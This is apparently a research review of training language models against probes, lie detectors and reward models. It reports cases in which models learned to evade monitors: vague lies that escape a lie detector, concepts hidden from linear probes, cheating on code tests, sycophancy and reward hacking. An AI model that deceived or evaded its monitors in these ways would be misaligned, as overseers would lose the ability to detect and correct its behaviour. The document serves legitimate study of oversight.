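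The new behaviour withstood the removal of the directions that produce refusals, but not ordinary fine-tuning. Removing those directions raised the harmfulness of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained against updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07, which makes sense for models that hardly ever refuse. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness of the Llama model trained against an updated group of probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the original model rose only to 0.12. The paper suggests, but does not test, that further training overrides the small set of added weights that holds the new behaviour. The result counts against the hope that training on a model's internals changes it more deeply than training on its outputs.

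### Can an auditor still find the concept?

After models were trained against probes that were refitted after every step, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty. At the best layer in each model, the new probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 and 0.99 in the base models. However, the concepts became harder to detect in some later layers when the probes used in training were refitted from scratch each time.

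Fel and colleagues also found that new linear probes scored 0.84 to 0.86 where the original ones had failed. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below harmless ones, but new linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. Monitoring another layer with a probe fitted before training wouldn't have helped much, because such probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward, even though the loss was applied at layer 19.

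Fel and colleagues trained a model on number puzzles in which it could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target number. Penalizing the model with a probe's score during training, with gradients passing through the probe, nearly eliminated cheating. But the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 (chance is 0.5), while a new probe reached at least 0.97.

Their most direct evidence about the cause comes from adding the hinge loss to a penalty that had left the original probe mostly intact. This lowered the original probe's AUROC to 0.67 on Mistral (a drop of 0.15) and to 0.74 on Llama (a drop of 0.10). The damage was generally much smaller when they used the score only as a reward.

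Training also lowered the loss by pushing tokens out of it. The code ignored tokens with unusually large activations, and in long runs, gradients through the probe moved some tokens past the cutoff. A low loss could therefore mean that the penalty no longer applied to those tokens.

The main tests with new probes used BeaverTails answers, which the trained models read but didn't write, and the cheating test used transcripts from the base model. These tests show that a model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text, or permitted from forbidden actions, but not that a probe would catch the harmful answers the trained model itself still writes. This gap is important for an auditor because those answers may be the ones that training selected because the original probe missed them.

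A probe's success on familiar data can also be misleading. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* applied new dishonesty probes to MASK, the test on which honesty had improved, and they scored only about 0.7. Probes on the base model had scored 0.73, so training hadn't damaged the monitor, but the monitor had been weak before training.

### When refitting hides a concept

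A smaller experiment by Fel and colleagues shows how refitting could eventually defeat linear probes. They trained a small network on a task in which one feature was useful but unwanted, and regularly removed the direction that currently encoded it. When they removed it every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear code between removals, and a linear probe explained at least 90% of the feature's variance. When they removed it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe explained less than 2%, but a small neural network used as a probe explained 99%. The main network was still using the feature, since its accuracy immediately after a removal was 0.80 and the best possible accuracy without the feature was about 0.65.

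The network had learned to store roughly the product of the unwanted feature and another feature. This encoding works like the earlier pair of units whose signs agree when a concept is present. A linear probe cannot detect the unwanted feature from the product, but a reader that also has the other feature can recover it.

Something similar happened in a larger vision model when Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at a middle layer during training. A new linear probe for the unwanted background reached an AUROC of only 0.59 at that layer, while a nonlinear one exceeded 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again two layers later.

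The language models showed little sign of this. On the harmfulness data, nonlinear probes beat linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04, and by similar amounts in models trained without any harm penalty. One possible reason is that nothing in the harmfulness runs rewarded harmful answers, so the models gained little from preserving them in another form. The small network, by contrast, needed its unwanted feature to do well on the task. The risk should therefore be higher when the task rewards the bad behaviour. However, the puzzle experiment rewarded cheating, and linear probes could still detect it after 150 updates.

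### Penalizing what a model uses

Often the aim is only to stop a concept from influencing a decision. Fel and colleagues propose penalizing the model's reliance on the concept instead of its presence. Let s be an output, such as the model's preference for one answer over another, and v the direction that encodes the concept. The simplest version of the penalty is

(∇s · v)²

averaged over examples, where ∇s is the gradient of s with respect to the activations. It is zero when a small move along v leaves the output unchanged, and the activations can still vary along v.

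A closely related penalty kept sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user wrongly objects, from rising during preference training in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the original direction's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe was still perfect.

But the exact formula matters. The sycophancy version multiplies the gradient along v by the activation along v before squaring. An encoder can reduce this penalty by making the activation small, which erases the concept. When Fel and colleagues applied this version to the last layer of the vision model and kept updating v, it merged the representations of land and water backgrounds, while the simpler version left them separate.

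### Nanda's case for research

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in February 2026 that people should study this kind of training, but did not claim that companies should already use it on their most advanced models. Some properties, such as whether a model did the right thing for the right reason, may be much easier to specify through its internals than through its outputs. All training optimizes for some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and Nanda saw no reason in principle to accept this for outputs but forbid it for activations. He thought the answer depends on facts that experiments can establish. He doubted that interpretability was ready to serve as the final test of a model, since there was no lie detector he trusted.

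Critics replied that some detector has to stay out of training. If developers train on behaviour, an auditor can still check the activations behind it, but if they train on activations and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, the obvious possibility is that it just no longer shows up in the activations. The critics also expected companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone first proved it harmful, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that interpretability methods need not all fail together, so nonlinear probes or quite different methods may still work when linear probes fail.

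The later experiments support parts of both positions. Frozen probes failed much as the critics would predict. Updated probes did change behaviour, so evading the probe isn't always easier than changing the behaviour. Nanda had worried most about regularly retrained probes, because he expected them to produce representations that are hard to probe. This happened in the small network but not in the language models, even when the probe was refitted after every update. He also thought a new probe would probably still work after training against a frozen one, but a monitor fitted before training can't be relied on, whether the training probe is frozen or updated.

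The experiments on harmfulness, honesty and cheating used models with at most 14 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. Fifty rounds of 16 prompts each produce 800 answers. The jailbreak attacks in the September paper were not designed to defeat the probe-trained models, and the paper says these attacks can't establish that the models are secure. Fel and colleagues also leave open whether concepts stay readable in the largest models and training runs.

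*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* suggests a compromise in which developers train on interpretability tools last, with no capabilities training during or afterward, and run their safety evaluations on the version of the model from before this training. Otherwise, according to the essay, the model may relearn the bad behaviour in a form that is harder to detect. The fine-tuning result partly supports this, since 400 harmless conversations brought harmful answers back. The September paper doesn't report whether probes could still detect them.

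The most reassuring finding, that new probes work, also depends on having labels. Harmful answers are easy to collect, and people mostly agree on which ones are harmful. But if a model conceals its aims well, nobody may have reliable examples to fit a new probe on. An auditor would then have to rely on a probe fitted earlier or on other data, and gradients through the score did the most damage to probes fitted before training.

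## Using a detector's score as a label or a reward

Developers can also use a detector without sending gradients through it. The detector scores finished answers, and developers use the scores as rewards or to label one of two answers as better. Companies have long trained language models on scores like these. A reward model is often a linear layer on a language model's final activations, which makes it close to a probe, as noted in the discussion below Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026).

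### Selecting answers instead of changing activations

Suppose a model writes answer y with probability π(y), and a probe of its activations gives that answer a reward r(y). The gradient of the average reward with respect to the model's parameters has two parts:

∇E[r] = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇r(y)]

The first part makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second changes the activations behind an answer so that the same words get a higher score. Training through a probe uses the second part. Reinforcement learning leaves it out, so each update can only reinforce answers the model already samples, though many small updates can lead to answers the original model would almost never have written.

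*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* concludes that rewards from an accurate probe mostly reinforce real improvement. Suppose a model cheats in 16 of 32 answers and the probe catches 95% of those 16. On average, fewer than one cheating answer gets through, so about 95% of the answers that pass are honest.

If undetected cheating gets the same reward as honesty, training reinforces both about equally, and honest answers stay roughly 20 times as common as cheating ones. If undetected cheating gets a higher reward, its share of answers keeps growing, however rare it was at first, as long as the model samples it at all.

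A developer can also drop flagged answers from the update, so training neither rewards nor discourages them. *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 benchmark, includes this option and a penalty. Its Qwen model learned to cheat within about 100 steps in every observed run and then cheated 79% of the time in evaluation.

### Paying for undetected lies

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a case in which undetected lies are rewarded more than truthful answers. Their data set has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, and a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended age-inappropriate content to minors, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

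The experiment simulates a company with cheap labellers, who prefer lies they don't notice, and expensive labellers, who recognize every lie. A lie detector selects the answers that the expensive labellers review. The detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fitted to 5% of the examples. The reward is 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for an undetected lie and −1 for a detected lie.

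Cundy and Gleave turn these rewards into preference labels. The probability that the label favours answer a over answer b is

e^R(a) / (e^R(a) + e^R(b))

where R is the reward. An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie does so 12% of the time. The paper prints 5% for the detected lie, which would fit a reward of about −2 instead of −1.

They then trained models on the labels in two ways. DPO trains the model directly on the stored pairs. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, as Generative Adversarial Distillation does. It needs a reward model, which they trained on the same labels. They also added a KL penalty toward a fine-tuned reference model. The detector affects only the labels, so in GRPO the reward model has to learn from them which lies the detector misses.

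### Why the average detection rate misleads

Let t be the detection rate, the share of lies that the detector flags. If every lie had the same chance of detection, lying would earn on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, so honesty should have the higher average reward whenever the detection rate t is above one third. When t is 70%, a lie gets an average reward of −0.1.

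Yet models trained with GRPO still lied when the detection rate was well above one third. That rate is an average over the lies in the data set, and the model can learn to tell different lies. Suppose 70% of the lies in the data set are blunt denials, which the detector always flags, and 30% are vague half-truths, which it never flags. The average lie earns −0.1, but a vague one earns 2. Once the model tells only vague lies, the detection rate falls from 70% to zero. Honesty earns the most reward only if the detector catches more than a third of every kind of lie that the model can learn to tell selectively.

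The reward model also has to learn which lies escape detection. If it assigns a lie a probability u of escaping, the lie's expected reward is 2u − (1 − u) = 3u − 1, which exceeds 1 only if u is above two thirds. Better detectors leave fewer undetected lies to learn from. Among the 58,500 pairs used for preference learning, about 17,500 contain an undetected lie at a detection rate of 70%, but fewer than 3,000 do at 95%.

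Cundy and Gleave measured this with a reward model trained on the exact rewards. It recognized about 55% of undetected lies at a detection rate of 70% and about 35% at 88%. The main model was deceptive about 90% of the time at the lower rate and about 25% at the higher one, and they doubt that the reward model's smaller drop alone explains this larger one. The two-thirds threshold may explain part of it, because the main model needs only one kind of lie that exceeds the threshold, but they didn't test this.

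### Exploration, detector accuracy and the KL penalty

The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Training | Detection rate | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly to more than 85% once the detection rate fell below a threshold of about 60% to 75%, depending on the reward model. The threshold was higher for the reward model trained on exact rewards, which suggests that better reward models make the problem worse. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

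Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO compares eight of the model's own answers to the same question, so the model can learn which wording earns more reward. DPO trains on one fixed pair per question, and the model mostly learns how often the labels favour lies overall, which is about 30% of the time at a detection rate of 70%. But a deception rate just under 25% is no improvement on the original Llama model, which deceived in 22% of its answers.

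The KL penalty limits how far exploration can take the model. If training fully maximized the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, the final probability of each answer would be proportional to

π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the reference model. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, so training multiplies its odds against the truth by e^(1/β). This factor is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. Real training stops short of this optimum, and a learned reward model has its own scale, so these numbers are no guide to choosing β.

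The experiments show the same tendency. At a detection rate of about 70%, deception fell toward zero as β rose. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at β = 0.001 every answer followed the same template that began by citing "initial reports". β mattered much less when the detection rate was about 90%.

Raising the detection rate also produces more false alarms. The detector caught about 68% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 91% at 1%, but catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers. A company that pays for expensive human review of flagged answers has a financial reason to choose a less sensitive setting, and GRPO learned to deceive at such settings. A cheaper variant penalized every flagged answer without human review. In preliminary tests of this variant, the deception rate rose again at detection rates above 90%, perhaps because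 the false alarms gave the reward model more information about the detector.

Many of the lies the detector missed were vague. One test question was about a museum exhibit on a company's environmental record, part of which the museum's AI had made up. When an answer claimed that auditors had verified the record, the detector gave it a probability above 0.9999 of being a lie. A model trained with GRPO answered that the goals were part of the company's verified strategy and needed no independent verification, and the detector gave this answer a probability of 0.0006.

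Many other deceptive answers scored below the threshold used for labelling but well above truthful answers. With a lower threshold, the detector would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. The paper recommends training with detection rates above 90%, off-policy methods such as DPO, and a strong KL penalty toward an honest model. It also recommends keeping a separate monitor out of training.

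The results come from one data set and from chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and they show no clear trend with model size. The rewards are also a bad case, because they are explicitly set higher for an undetected lie than for the truth.

### Choosing training pairs with a toxicity probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried both using a probe's score as a label and sending gradients through the probe. They used a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 with no alignment training.

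In the experiment that used scores as labels, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. A scorer picked the least and most toxic reply to each comment, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. The scorer was a text classifier, a single linear probe of layer 20, or the average of ten such probes.

In the gradient route, the model was fine-tuned on toxic comments with a frozen probe's toxicity score added to the loss. This could help a model learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone. When there were ten probes, training rotated through them one at a time.

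The original model gave toxic replies about 22% to 23% of the time. The last two columns give the AUROC of probes not used in training, fitted before and after training respectively.

| Training | Toxic replies | Earlier probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
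| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

With DPO, toxicity stayed easier to detect when a probe supplied the labels than when the text classifier did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to tell preferred from rejected replies by their probe scores gives the model an incentive to keep the features the probe uses. Training with the probe's gradient reduced toxicity by only 3 points compared with fine-tuning without a probe.

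The evidence is weak, however. Each result comes from a single random seed, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so differences of 3 or 4 points could easily be noise. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 replies, the 0.770 is based on only 11 toxic ones and has a standard error of about 0.09. The two routes also differ in their training data as well as in the gradient, since DPO used the model's own replies and fine-tuning used human-written comments. Because toxicity is easy to recognize in text, the experiment doesn't test the case where a probe would be most useful.

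A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* guessed that using a probe as a reward would do more lasting damage than using its gradient. Training on the gradient may defeat only that probe, while evasion learned through reinforcement learning might generalize to other probes. These DPO results don't show such damage, but DPO on stored pairs explores much less than reinforcement learning does.

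### Why ten probes can work like one

An ensemble should help if its probes have different weaknesses. Wehner and Fritz fitted each probe to a different set of 500 replies, and the probes' weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. But ten probes reduced toxicity no more than one did, with either DPO or fine-tuning. Compared with one probe, ten made toxicity easier to detect after DPO but not after fine-tuning. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also found no consistent benefit from larger groups.

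The probes could detect the same thing even if their cosine similarity is low. Suppose each probe's weights combine one shared direction with independent noise from its small training set. An average similarity of 0.25 between probes then means that each has a similarity of 0.5 to the shared direction. Averaging ten probes cancels much of the noise and raises this to 0.88. The ensemble is then a more accurate version of a single detector, and a model that moves its activations along the shared direction evades all ten probes at once.

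Wehner and Fritz also compared ways of combining ten probes in the gradient route. Averaged over four penalty weights, toxicity was 35% when training cycled through the probes in a fixed order and 39% with either averaged scores or a randomly chosen probe, but these differences are also within the noise. Fitting a new probe after training restored most of the accuracy and takes less computation than using an ensemble, so they consider ensembles largely unnecessary when new labels are available. Training several detectors is more useful when they differ in layer, data or type, and when some are kept out of training.

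### Rewards from a frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact. They worked at Goodfire with Gemma 3 12B. Checking a claim with a search engine and a large model is too expensive to do millions of times, so they trained probes to predict the result:

1. Gemma answers questions that call for many facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, labels the claims as supported or false.
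2. One probe learns to find the claims in Gemma's text, and a second learns to predict which ones are false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short response.
4. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score the response. Training multiplies this score by the original Gemma's ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic.

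The trained model writes a response, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the same text, and probes score the copy's activations to supply the reward. Because the score depends only on the words, ∇r is exactly zero in the equation at the start of this section.

The main advantage of running the probes on a frozen copy of the model is that changes in the trained model's representations can't affect the reward, even by accident. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary, says the frozen copy prevents gradients from flowing through the probes, but ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't send gradients through them even if they ran on the trained model.

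The frozen copy doesn't prevent evasion through wording. The lie detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiment also used the original model's activations, and GRPO training still produced lies that the detector missed.

Overall, hallucinations fell by 58%, but only part of this came from training:

- The trained model on its own produced 10% fewer hallucinations.
- Inserting its corrections into the running text accounted for another 35 points, because they made later errors less likely.
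- The corrections and retractions themselves accounted for the remaining 13 points.

The 58% reduction also depends on sampling 32 responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose one. With the same detection probes and inserted corrections, the original Gemma reduced hallucinations by about 31%. At test time, the probes caught 56% of hallucinations, and the trained model properly handled 58% of the ones they caught.

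The model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't reduce its errors by making fewer claims. Gemini chose its answers over the original model's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, which suggests overall quality hardly changed. Scoring responses over the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini with search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

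Prasad and colleagues also switched the reward probes to the trained model's activations when choosing among responses. The rates of successful corrections and retractions stayed about the same, so in this one run the probes remained useful after training. They conclude that learning the wanted behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probes, but note that further optimization might change this.

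A bad correction that fooled the probes earned no more reward than a good one, unlike the undetected lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. The ratings for readability and relevance also ruled out some simple tricks. However, Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results. If the model had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes, the main measurements would not have shown it, although Prasad and colleagues also checked samples by hand.

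### An accurate probe that failed as a reward

A probe's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show that it is safe to use as a reward. For a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on puzzles where it had to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. After ordinary reinforcement learning with an exact checker, a linear probe could tell correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

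When the probe's score became the only reward, accuracy fell by 25 points. The model had learned to produce stylistic features that went with correct answers in the probe's training data. Picking the best of 16 answers can make a rare kind of answer at most 16 times as common, whereas the repeated updates of reinforcement learning can make it dominate.

Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the checker's, as *Right in the Right Way* did with a discriminator's. Their checker gave a wrong answer at most 0.1, so style could no longer make up for a mistake. The gain in accuracy over using the checker alone wasn't statistically significant. Developers want to use probes for properties such as honesty because no checker like this is available for them.

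### Byrnes's separation of beliefs and desires

Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* suggests changing which part of the model the reward can train. He starts from compassion, where people can feel bad just because they believe a distant friend is suffering. Some part of the brain must therefore read beliefs and turn them into a reward. He regards this as a natural form of training on interpretability, and asks why it doesn't teach people to hide their beliefs from the part that reads them.

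His answer is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Prediction errors update the beliefs, while reward updates the desires, which assign a value to each thought or plan. A detector can read the beliefs and influence the reward, but the reward changes only the desires, so training doesn't directly push the beliefs into a form that the detector can't read. In a language model, by contrast, the same weights hold both beliefs and desires.

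On February 13, 2026, Byrnes added a correction to the essay about the case where the belief system already contains two deceptive plans, one that triggers a detector and one that doesn't. Nothing in his design would create the second plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward will make it more common. A plan that only partly evades the detector might earn some reward too, so training could reach full evasion in small steps. Something similar happened to Llama when GRPO reinforced the vague lies that the detector missed. Byrnes still thinks his design is less obviously doomed than training a language model this way, because the reward can't directly rewrite the beliefs.

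People can also learn to avoid situations that trigger an innate reaction. In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes gives the example of autistic adults who find such reactions overwhelming and learn early to avoid eye contact. They still understand that someone is angry, but the automatic response no longer occurs, so the belief stays accurate while its link to the reward weakens.

A frozen copy provides part of this separation, since training can't change the activations that the probes read. But the copy also keeps the original model's errors. If the original model represented a false claim as true, the probes may reward the trained model for repeating it. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks four options from least to most promising: gradients through a probe, ordinary rewards, rewards from a frozen copy, and Byrnes's design, which its author expects to be hard to apply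 to language models. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested gradient routing, which would apply rewards from interpretability only to the parameters responsible for desires. It isn't clear whether a language model has such parameters, or whether developers could create them without making the model less capable.

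## Training an overseer against an adversary

In the previous section, a model exposed a detector's weaknesses by learning to exploit them during its own training. Developers can also search for such weaknesses beforehand by training a network solely to fool the detector. They then discard this adversary and keep the detector, or critic, as an overseer, which is a model that judges, rewards or monitors another model.

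The usual loop has four steps:

1. Freeze the overseer and train an adversary to write answers that the overseer misjudges.
2. Label the adversary's answers as good or bad.
3. Retrain the overseer with these answers added to its data.
4. Repeat with a new adversary until the search stops finding errors.

Step 2 is the hard part. The overseer can't supply the labels, because the adversary's training selects answers that the overseer gets wrong. People could supply them, but if human labels were cheap, there would be less need for an overseer. Each method below uses a substitute for human judgement, and the overseer learns the substitute's mistakes.

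### Disagreement between reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model as the substitute. Their adversary is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning. Let R₁ be the target's score for an answer and R₂ the second model's score, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adversary's reward is

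R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ is above the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. Answers below this threshold always earn less.

Suppose λ = 10, one of the values tested. An answer that scores 0.5 with the target and −2 with the second model gets a reward of 20.5. An answer that scores 2 with both gets −18, even if it is nonsense. Training therefore leads the adversary toward answers on which the two models disagree and away from errors they share.

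Disagreement is usually a poor guide to quality. Bukharin and colleagues used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, and found that disagreement correlated with its score at only −0.05 among ordinary answers, but at −0.70 among the adversary's answers. They therefore keep only the adversary's answers with unusually high disagreement, and pair each one with an ordinary answer that scored above average. They label the ordinary answer as better, without a person checking.

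The attack worked on three reward models that were among the best at the time. Human judges compared pairs of answers. The model with 27 billion parameters had scored the answer they judged worse higher in 100% of pairs, the one with 70 billion in 83%, and the one with 340 billion in 79%. Two simpler attacks succeeded at most 24% of the time. Each model had a different weakness, and the high-scoring answers had defects that would be obvious to a reader.

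Bukharin and colleagues used smaller reward models for the retraining experiments. They added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more pairs per round worsened the final results, perhaps because the adversary's answers are too similar to one another.

The main test of the new reward is to train an ordinary language model on it. With real preference data, the language model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as it did with an ordinary reward model. In a simulated setting, its best performance improved only slightly. Adversarial training therefore mainly delayed the point at which the model started gaming the reward. The reward model's score on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. The full process took 672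 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

### Labels from known rankings

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, get their labels from rankings that people have already made. If people preferred answer A to answer B, then B shouldn't outscore A after someone scrambles a few of its words. An unrelated sentence inserted into A shouldn't raise A's score either. For each training text, they make one such change and add the penalty

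max(0, score after the change − score before)²

to the reward model's loss. The same idea works for models that rank search results.

They then attacked the finished reward models with three kinds of edits. Random edits misspell, swap, repeat or delete words and characters. Gradient-guided edits replace tokens selected using the reward model's gradient. Language-model edits replace words with plausible alternatives, and none of the training methods used them. Each attack tried up to 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. The table shows the average number of steps before a rejected answer outscored the preferred one, counting failed attacks as 512 steps. The last column shows how often an inserted sentence raised the preferred answer's score.

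| Changes used in training | Random edits | Gradient-guided edits | Language-model edits | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 94 | 49 | 2.3% |
| Random edits | 256 | 176 | 71 | 1.8% |
| Gradient-guided edits | 226 | 258 | 76 | 2.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 163 | 142 | 74 | 0.03% |
| All of these, plus small shifts of the token embeddings | 276 | 272 | 83 | 0.03% |

Training on one kind of edit also helped against the others, including the kind that none of the methods trained on. But language-model edits still succeeded 97% of the time against the model with combined training, so the training slowed this attack but didn't stop it. Only training on inserted sentences gave much protection against inserted sentences. In a model that ranks search results, training on random edits slightly raised the success rate of inserted sentences, from 21% to 23%.

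These labels become less reliable as the edits add up. After 80 word replacements, a rejected answer may mean something different and could be better than the original. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that some language-model edits that raise the score may be valid.

They also trained 8-billion-parameter language models, some on the ordinary reward model and some on the hardened one. An AI judge preferred answers from the models trained on the hardened reward in 46% of comparisons and answers from the others in 43%, with the rest tied. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46% and 40%. Both differences were statistically significant. The models trained on the hardened reward also drifted less from their starting point.

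### An Auditor for a frozen reward model

Instead of repairing the reward model, developers can train another network to recognize when its score is undeserved. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, call this network the Auditor. It reads the reward model's last hidden layer, which makes it a nonlinear probe. The adversary, called the Hacker, is a language model with the reward

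R + 0.5 log A

where R is the reward model's score and A is the Auditor's probability that the answer deserves it. A KL penalty keeps the Hacker's text plausible.

The Auditor's examples of genuine quality are answers that people preferred and that also pass a check specific to the task. Examples of exploits are harder to get, because the Hacker sometimes writes good answers. Beigi and colleagues select its most suspicious answers with the score

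(1 − C) × G.

G is the amount by which the reward for the Hacker's answer exceeds the reward for the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then G = 2. C is the cosine similarity, in the reward model's activations, between the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer and the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. With G = 2, the result is 1.6 when C = 0.2, which suggests an exploit, but only 0.2 when C = 0.9.

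This label assumes that an answer is probably bad if it scores far above the known good answer and differs from the rejected one in an unusual way. It would therefore mislabel an excellent answer of an unfamiliar kind. Still, the assumption worked well in the experiments, where an Auditor trained on these labels had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.80 when task metrics confirmed the exploits and 0.58 when the negative examples were random. Using G alone gave 0.78.

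The Hacker and the Auditor train together, so they need the same kinds of precautions as a GAN. At first, the Auditor updates once for every five Hacker updates. Later, it updates only while the Hacker is fooling it. A buffer keeps up to 1,000 old exploits that the Auditor still misses, and the Hacker trains against a slowly moving average of the Auditor.

Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary language model with the reward

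R × A^γ

where γ is 2 or 3. With γ = 2, an answer keeps 81% of its reward if A is 0.9 and 4% if A is 0.2. Like the product of verifier and discriminator scores in *Right in the Right Way*, this requires positive rewards. The product is a poor reward for the Hacker, since honest, high-quality answers also earn a lot. When they tried it, the share of the Hacker's answers that were verified exploits fell from 71% to 44%.

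The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy is how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. Cheating means passing visible code tests without solving the problem.

| Reward used in training | Sycophancy | Answer length in tokens | Cheating on code | Hidden code tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
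| Reward model hardened by Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Ordinary reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor clearly did best, though the model still cheated almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining a reward model is a one-time repair, whereas the Auditor acts throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen at this stage, so the model trains against a fixed target in both cases. The Auditor's advantage could instead come from its earlier training against a Hacker that kept adapting to it, or from how it is used in the reward.

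The detection figures are also hard to reconcile. For sycophancy, the paper reports error rates of 6.8% and 8.6% on the two kinds of answers. These error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.85, but the paper gives 0.82. The figures presumably come from different sets of answers.

### Who commits first

If a question has a correct answer, the overseer can be a verifier, which reads an argument and decides whether to accept its conclusion. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a verifier together with a prover that writes the arguments. The verifier is trained to decide correctly, while the prover is trained to make the verifier answer "yes" whether or not that is correct. The aim is a verifier that is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince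 it when the answer is no.

Whether the game produces such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. A small example, adapted from their proof, shows why. The correct answer is yes half the time, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover has two policies:

- The informative policy sends 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.
- The vague policy always sends 2.

The prover's loss is −log₂ of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". This loss can be infinite in the original example, so here we keep the verifier's probabilities between 1% and 99%. The table shows the prover's average loss.

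| Prover's policy | Prover commits first | Verifier commits first to accepting only message 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Vague | 1.00 | 6.64 |

If the prover commits first, the verifier adapts to its policy. Informative messages let the verifier reject every false claim, which gives the prover a loss of 6.64 each time. Vague messages leave the verifier at 50%, which gives the prover a loss of only 1. The prover therefore sends vague messages, and the verifier learns nothing from them.

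If the verifier commits first to accepting only message 1, a vague policy never convinces it. The informative policy then has the lower loss, because it convinces the verifier when the answer is yes. The verifier's average loss is about 0.01, compared with 1 if it always answered 50%.

When the prover moves first, the failure depends on the logarithm in the loss. If the prover instead maximized the average probability of yes, both policies would score 50%, and training would not favor vagueness.

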